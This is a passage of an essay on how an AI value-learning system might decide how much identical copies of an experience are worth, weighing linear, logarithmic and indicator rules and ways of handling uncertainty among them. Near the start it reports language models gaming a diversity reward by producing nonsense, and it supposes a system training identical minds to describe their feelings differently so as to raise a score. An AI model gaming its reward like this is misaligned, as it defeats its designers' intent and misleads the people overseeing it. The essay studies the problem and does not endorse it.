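Comparing meanings doesn't guarantee success, however. Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, let three copies of a model talk to one another for up to 1,000 rounds. The vocabulary kept growing, but the conversations stayed close in meaning to where they had started. None of the thirteen remedies they tried reliably helped. Training that rewarded diversity was the only one that significantly increased the difference in meaning between separate conversations, but it did so by making each conversation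 degenerate into repetitive, often nonsensical text. The repeated text differed from one conversation to the next, so the measure counted it as variety.

### From outputs to experiences

These experiments don't show which *g* is correct. A joke is worth less the second time because the listener has already heard it, and the hundredth visit to a room is worth less because the agent knows what is there. Both reasons depend on an observer who remembers the earlier copies, so neither applies to the two garden runs, which have no such observer.

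The convergence of language models is also weak evidence that a linear system would fill the world with copies of one experience. In both cases, scoring each item separately leaves no reason to avoid repeats. But language models converge partly because raters prefer typical text, a preference a linear system would not have.

The experiments are more informative about trivial variants, showing that the problem arises in practice, even in fairly small models that nobody asked to look for loopholes. Training reinforced whatever raised the score, including foreign languages and nonsense. A more capable system might find variants that are harder to notice, or it might better understand what its designers meant by variety. These studies don't settle which is more likely.

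Researchers could find and fix these failures because they could read the output, see that the text was nonsense, and label pairs of answers as equivalent or different. Nobody can label pairs of experiences this way, because what matters is what they are like from the inside. If designers asked the digital minds to describe their experiences and rewarded the system when the descriptions differed in meaning, the system could raise its score by training minds with identical feelings to describe them differently.

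## What a value-learning system could infer about copies

Even if people could reliably say which experiences were alike, a value-learning system would still have to infer from human choices how much weight to give copies, and those choices almost never involve copies.

### Why ordinary choices fit every rule

Suppose a system has watched 1,000 people make each of four choices. A garden afternoon is worth 10, a seaside afternoon 9, a concert 6 and a toothache −4, and no experience occurs more than once.

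| First option or second option | Linear | Logarithmic | Indicator | People choosing the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garden, or seaside | 10 or 9 | 10 or 9 | 10 or 9 | 730 |
| Garden, or seaside and concert | 10 or 15 | 10 or 15 | 10 or 15 | 5 |
| Garden and toothache, or concert | 6 or 6 | 6 or 6 | 6 or 6 | 498 |
| Seaside and toothache, or concert | 5 or 6 | 5 or 6 | 5 or 6 | 272 |

People don't always choose the better option, so the system needs a model of how often they do. In a common model, the chance of choosing the first option is 1/(1 + *e*^(−*d*)), where *d* is how much better the first option is than the second. This predicts 731, 7, 500 and 269, which is close to what people did.

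All three rules give the same prediction because *g*(0) = 0 and *g*(1) = 1 in each. The choices therefore can't make the system favour one rule over another, however many of the same kind it observes. Any other *g* with those two values fits the choices equally well, including one that makes the thousandth copy harmful.

The rules recommend different choices once there are 1,000 copies:

| Options | Linear | Logarithmic | Indicator |
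|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 garden copies, or 5 different experiences worth 9 each | Copies (10,000 to 45) | Copies (99.7 to 45) | Different (45 to 10) |
| 1,000 garden copies, or 20 different experiences worth 9 each | Copies (10,000 to 180) | Different (180 to 99.7) | Different (180 to 10) |

In an essay on AI and human values, Joe Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander's comparison of moral systems to train lines that share a track across San Francisco and then end on opposite sides of the map. Similarly, views on how identical experiences add up agree when there is only one copy (*n* = 1) and diverge when there are more.

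Experience won't correct the system afterwards either. Carlsmith quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's point that reality "hits back" at false beliefs but not at a mistaken goal, because false beliefs lead to wrong predictions. A system with the wrong *g* could run the garden program on every computer it had without ever observing anything that contradicted its values.

### The nearest evidence

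The system could extrapolate from cases that resemble copying. A commenter on *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* suggests identical twins, and points out that nobody has proposed that twins should share one person's moral weight. This case would support the linear rule. But people also delete duplicate files and photographs without regret, which would support something like the indicator rule. Neither case is a good guide, because twins have different experiences and files have none. The system would already need to know how much copies matter to decide which case a copied mind resembles more.

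The same commenter thinks our moral instincts give no clear answer, and finds this convenient because it leaves many ethical systems compatible with human values. The commenter would choose one that stops people from copying themselves to win votes. Shulman and Bostrom's idea of shared voting power has the same purpose, but the commenter extends it to moral weight, which all of a person's copies would share even after their lives diverged. Under all three rules, however, a thousand copies would each count in full once their experiences differed.

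A system built on a language model would also learn from what people write about copies, most of which comes from a small number of philosophers and forum writers. MacAskill notes in *The Saturation View* that people normally use the phrase "tiling the universe with hedonium" pejoratively. A system could learn that people disapprove without learning whether they object to the copying, to pleasure as the only goal, or to an AI taking over the universe.

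If the evidence doesn't favor one rule, the system might prefer the simplest. Another commenter on Dai's essay suggests scoring a moral principle by 1/(*b* × *D*), where *b* is the number of bits needed to state the principle and *D* measures how far the actions it recommends differ from those the commenter endorses. In the four choices above, *D* is the same for every rule, so only *b* matters. The length of a rule depends on the programming language, though the formula *n* looks shorter than log2(1 + *n*). An engineer's choice of data structure could even determine the rule by accident. Adding up the values of experiences stored in a list gives the linear rule, but the same instruction gives the indicator rule if the experiences are stored in a set, which discards duplicates automatically.

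### Questions that would separate the rules

The system could instead ask people directly. A good question would avoid gambles, deaths and prices, which complicate the existing thought experiments and polls. For example, the system could ask how many different experiences, each as good as the garden experience, would be worth as much as 1,000 copies of the garden experience, and how many would be worth as much as a million copies.

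| Rule | Answer for 1,000 copies | Answer for 1,000,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Cube root of *n* | 10 | 100 |
| Logarithmic | 10 | 20 |
| Saturating, with a ceiling of 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Indicator | 1 | 1 |

The first question alone can't distinguish the three middle rules, which have very different consequences for large numbers. (The saturating rule here is 10*n*/(*n* + 9).)

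The system would also have to specify that 1,000 copies produce 1,000 separate experiences. Otherwise, people might answer "one" only because they believe in Unification. The system should then repeat the questions for pains, since people may discount repeated joy but not repeated agony. It should also repeat them for gardens that differ by one flower, to check whether the answers lead to the one-bit problem.

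I would give the answers some weight, but not much. Someone who can't picture the difference between a thousand and a million may give answers that level off for any large number, which would look like a discount for copies. As a control, the system could ask how much better it is to create a million different happy people than a thousand. If those answers level off too, the cause is the size of the numbers. People without a settled view may also make one up on the spot, and the question's wording could influence it. Answers that stay the same when the system rewords the question deserve more trust, but a system deciding about trillions of copies would still be extrapolating far beyond anything it had asked.

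### A mind without boredom

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argues that a future can lose nearly all its value if the system shaping it lacks one part of human values. He imagines a mind that has almost every human value but lacks boredom, so it replays a single highly optimised experience until the end of time.

Yudkowsky argues that trying new things is useful only up to a point, so an intelligent system need not develop boredom. Most maximisers would explore while searching was likely to be worthwhile, then repeat the best option they had found. Humans want steady novelty for its own sake, which he considers a peculiarity of how we evolved.

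People get bored with only some kinds of repetition. In another essay, *In Praise of Boredom*, Yudkowsky points out that nobody would want to get bored with breathing. A system would therefore have to learn which repetitions people mind.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, doubts that a trained system would leave boredom out of the values it learns. A face without a nose looks badly wrong, but AI systems trained on photographs hardly ever produce one. Someone writing down human values from memory might forget boredom, as a child drawing a face from memory might forget the nose. A system that learns from many examples is more likely to make small errors throughout, and Grace says she can't describe any small error in a system's values that would be catastrophic.

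Her reply is convincing about ordinary boredom, since people constantly complain about monotony and a system trained on their writing would probably learn that they dislike it. But they complain about repetition they remember, and nobody in an exact copy remembers the others. A system could learn human boredom perfectly, run a billion copies of the garden, and correctly predict that nobody in them would be bored. To avoid making the copies, it would have to learn that repetition is bad even when nobody notices it, and the examples don't show whether people believe that.

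Copies may also provide the small but catastrophic error Grace was looking for. Suppose the logarithmic rule is correct, but the system learns a *g* that is 99.9% logarithmic and 0.1% linear:

| Copies | Correct *g* | Learned *g* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 3.46 | 3.47 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 1,020 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 29.9 | 1,000,030 |

A test with ten copies probably wouldn't reveal the error, but a system with enough computers would build a monoculture because of it. Carlsmith describes the general problem that two measures of value may agree closely on familiar outcomes but can diverge across the much larger range that a powerful optimiser searches. Face generators aren't tested in this way when they produce typical faces instead of searching for the image with the highest possible score.

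People disagree about whether the result would be a catastrophe. Some of Carlsmith's friends are comfortable with repeating the best experience forever. If they still felt that way after careful reflection, a system that learned its values from them would create the future Yudkowsky considers worthless, without making any mistake about what they want.

### A simple formula or whatever people prefer

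Dai wrote the 2009 essay partly to dispute another of Yudkowsky's claims, that individual people's preferences are complex but the method of combining them should be simple. Adding up everyone's welfare is a simple method, and Dai thinks it gives the wrong answer about the hundred simulations.

The participant who considered human values a mass of irreducible data compared theorising about them to looking for animals shaped like the continents, because any match would be too inaccurate to be useful. Dai worried about a subtle bug in the extracted preferences. The participant replied that the system would act on the preferences without producing a list to inspect, so its builders would have to understand the method itself, probably by trying it on simple examples first. Dai asked whether those examples would be the preferences of a hydrogen atom, a DNA molecule or a microbe. The participant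 didn't know, and thought an atom might be no simpler than a person.

A more practical test would use a simulated person who follows a known rule. If this person values copies logarithmically but only ever chooses between single experiences, a sound method should report that their rule can't be determined from these choices. If it confidently reports one rule, it has a bug or a hidden assumption. However, passing this test wouldn't show which rule real people would endorse.

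Writing down a formula lets people work out its consequences before a system acts on it. Dai's commenter with the cinema example took this approach, looking for a rule that would make an AI "behave properly". The commenter proposed that an AI about to clone itself should value the result at the *average* of what its clones will get. Ten thousand clones watching the same film are then worth no more than one, so the AI declines the special offer. But the commenter chose this rule because they had already judged that accepting would be insane, and a supporter of the linear rule would use their own judgment to design the opposite rule.

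Dai still regards the problem as open. In November 2025, Dai published *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, a list of AI-related problems that Dai wants researchers, company leaders and governments to recognise. The list includes problems with utilitarianism and links to the 2009 essay.

### When the system is unsure

The evidence may never settle which rule to use, so a system could divide its credence among the candidates and maximise expected value. Suppose it has 10% credence in the linear rule and 45% in each of the other two, and is considering creating a million copies of an experience worth 1.

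| Rule | Credence | Value of a million copies | Contribution to expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 10% | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Logarithmic | 45% | 19.9 | 9 |
| Indicator | 45% | 1 | 0.45 |

The linear rule supplies more than 99.9% of the total. The system would choose these copies over 50,000 different, equally good experiences, even though it is 90% confident that the copies are worth less than 20 of them. In the earlier example with a budget of 97 units, it would make 87 copies of the best experience, 7 of the second and 3 of the third. With ten times the budget, it would make 958, 9 and 3.

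Reducing the credence in the linear rule only raises the number of copies at which the problem appears. With a credence of one in a million, the rule still contributes a million units to the expected value of a trillion copies.

Peter Eckersley drew a more general conclusion in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019). Philosophers have proved that no ranking of populations can satisfy certain sets of conditions, even though each condition seems very hard to give up. Eckersley argued that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about human lives therefore shouldn't maximise a single, certain objective. As alternatives, he considered a partial ranking that leaves some options uncompared and a probability distribution over complete rankings. He also proved lower bounds on how much uncertainty the impossibility results imply.

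With a partial ranking, a system could prefer one option to another only if all three rules agreed. It would choose 1,000 different experiences over 1,000 copies that were no better, but it could not rank a million copies against 50,000 different experiences. It would still have to act, so the result would depend on the default its designers had chosen.

With a distribution over rankings, the system could choose whichever option is better according to most of its credence. This ignores how large the numbers are, so the linear rule no longer dominates, but the preferences can form a circle:

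| Option | Linear | Logarithmic | Indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| X: 1,000 copies worth 1 each, and a single experience worth 9 | 1,009 | 19 | 10 |
| Y: 100 copies worth 8 each | 800 | 53 | 8 |
| Z: 40 different experiences worth 1 each | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The linear and indicator views, which together hold 55% of the system's credence, rank X above Y. The linear and logarithmic views, also with 55%, rank Y above Z. The logarithmic and indicator views, with 90%, rank Z above X. So whichever option the system picks, views holding most of its credence rank another option higher.

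### Normalising, bargaining, dividing and waiting

The linear rule dominates partly because we assumed that one copy is worth the same amount under every rule. If we instead make a million copies worth 1 under every rule, the 50,000 different experiences are worth 0.05 under the linear rule, about 2,500 under the logarithmic rule and 50,000 under the indicator rule, so the system chooses them over the million copies by a huge margin. The original scale has a better justification, since people can agree about how good a single experience is while disagreeing about copies, but anyone who adopts it has to accept that the linear rule dominates.

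Another way to normalise is to give each rule's best available option a score of 1 and its worst a score of 0. If the only options are a million copies or 50,000 different experiences, the copies score 0.1 and the different experiences 0.9. But irrelevant options can change the decision. Suppose the system could also create ten million different pains worth −1 each, which nobody would want. The worst option under every rule is now worth −10,000,000. The copies then score 0.9955 and the different experiences 0.9914, so the system switches to the copies. We can't avoid this by scaling each rule over all possible worlds, because the linear and logarithmic rules have no highest value.

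A system could also imitate a negotiation in which each rule has a delegate, with influence proportional to the system's credence. Suppose it has a million units of computing, and each unit can run either a copy worth 10 or a new experience worth 9. The linear delegate loses only 10% if every unit goes to new experiences, while the other two lose almost everything if every unit goes to copies. A standard bargaining formula, due to John Nash, looks for the agreement with the largest product of the delegates' gains over what they would get without one. With the credences as exponents, the result depends on what happens if talks fail:

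- If nobody gets anything, the formula puts all the computing into new experiences.
- If each delegate controls a share of the computing equal to their credence, the linear delegate can make 100,000 copies alone and won't accept fewer. The others won't accept more.

Nothing the system has learned about human values says which fallback is right, so the designers would have to choose one.

Dividing the resources in proportion to credence avoids the negotiation but can waste a lot. In the example with 97 units and three types, the indicator rule's share is about 44 units, but satisfying the rule takes at most 3. The rest could go to the other rules, but that brings back the negotiation. Some decisions also can't be divided, such as whether to end a particular digital mind to make room for another.

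Finally, the system could wait until people had thought about the question for longer. Waiting favours the rules that discount copies, even though it sounds neutral. If the system's computers will last a hundred years and it leaves them idle for ten, it loses a tenth of what it could have achieved under the linear rule, but nothing under the indicator rule if it can still run every type once in the remaining ninety.

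Waiting also helps only if the extra thought produces an answer. Carlsmith thinks nobody has properly defended the convenient hypothesis that humans would converge on the same values after reflection. Dai has some hope for future AI advisers, but doubts that people are paying enough attention to whether those advisers will be good at philosophy. Meanwhile, other people with computers may start making copies.
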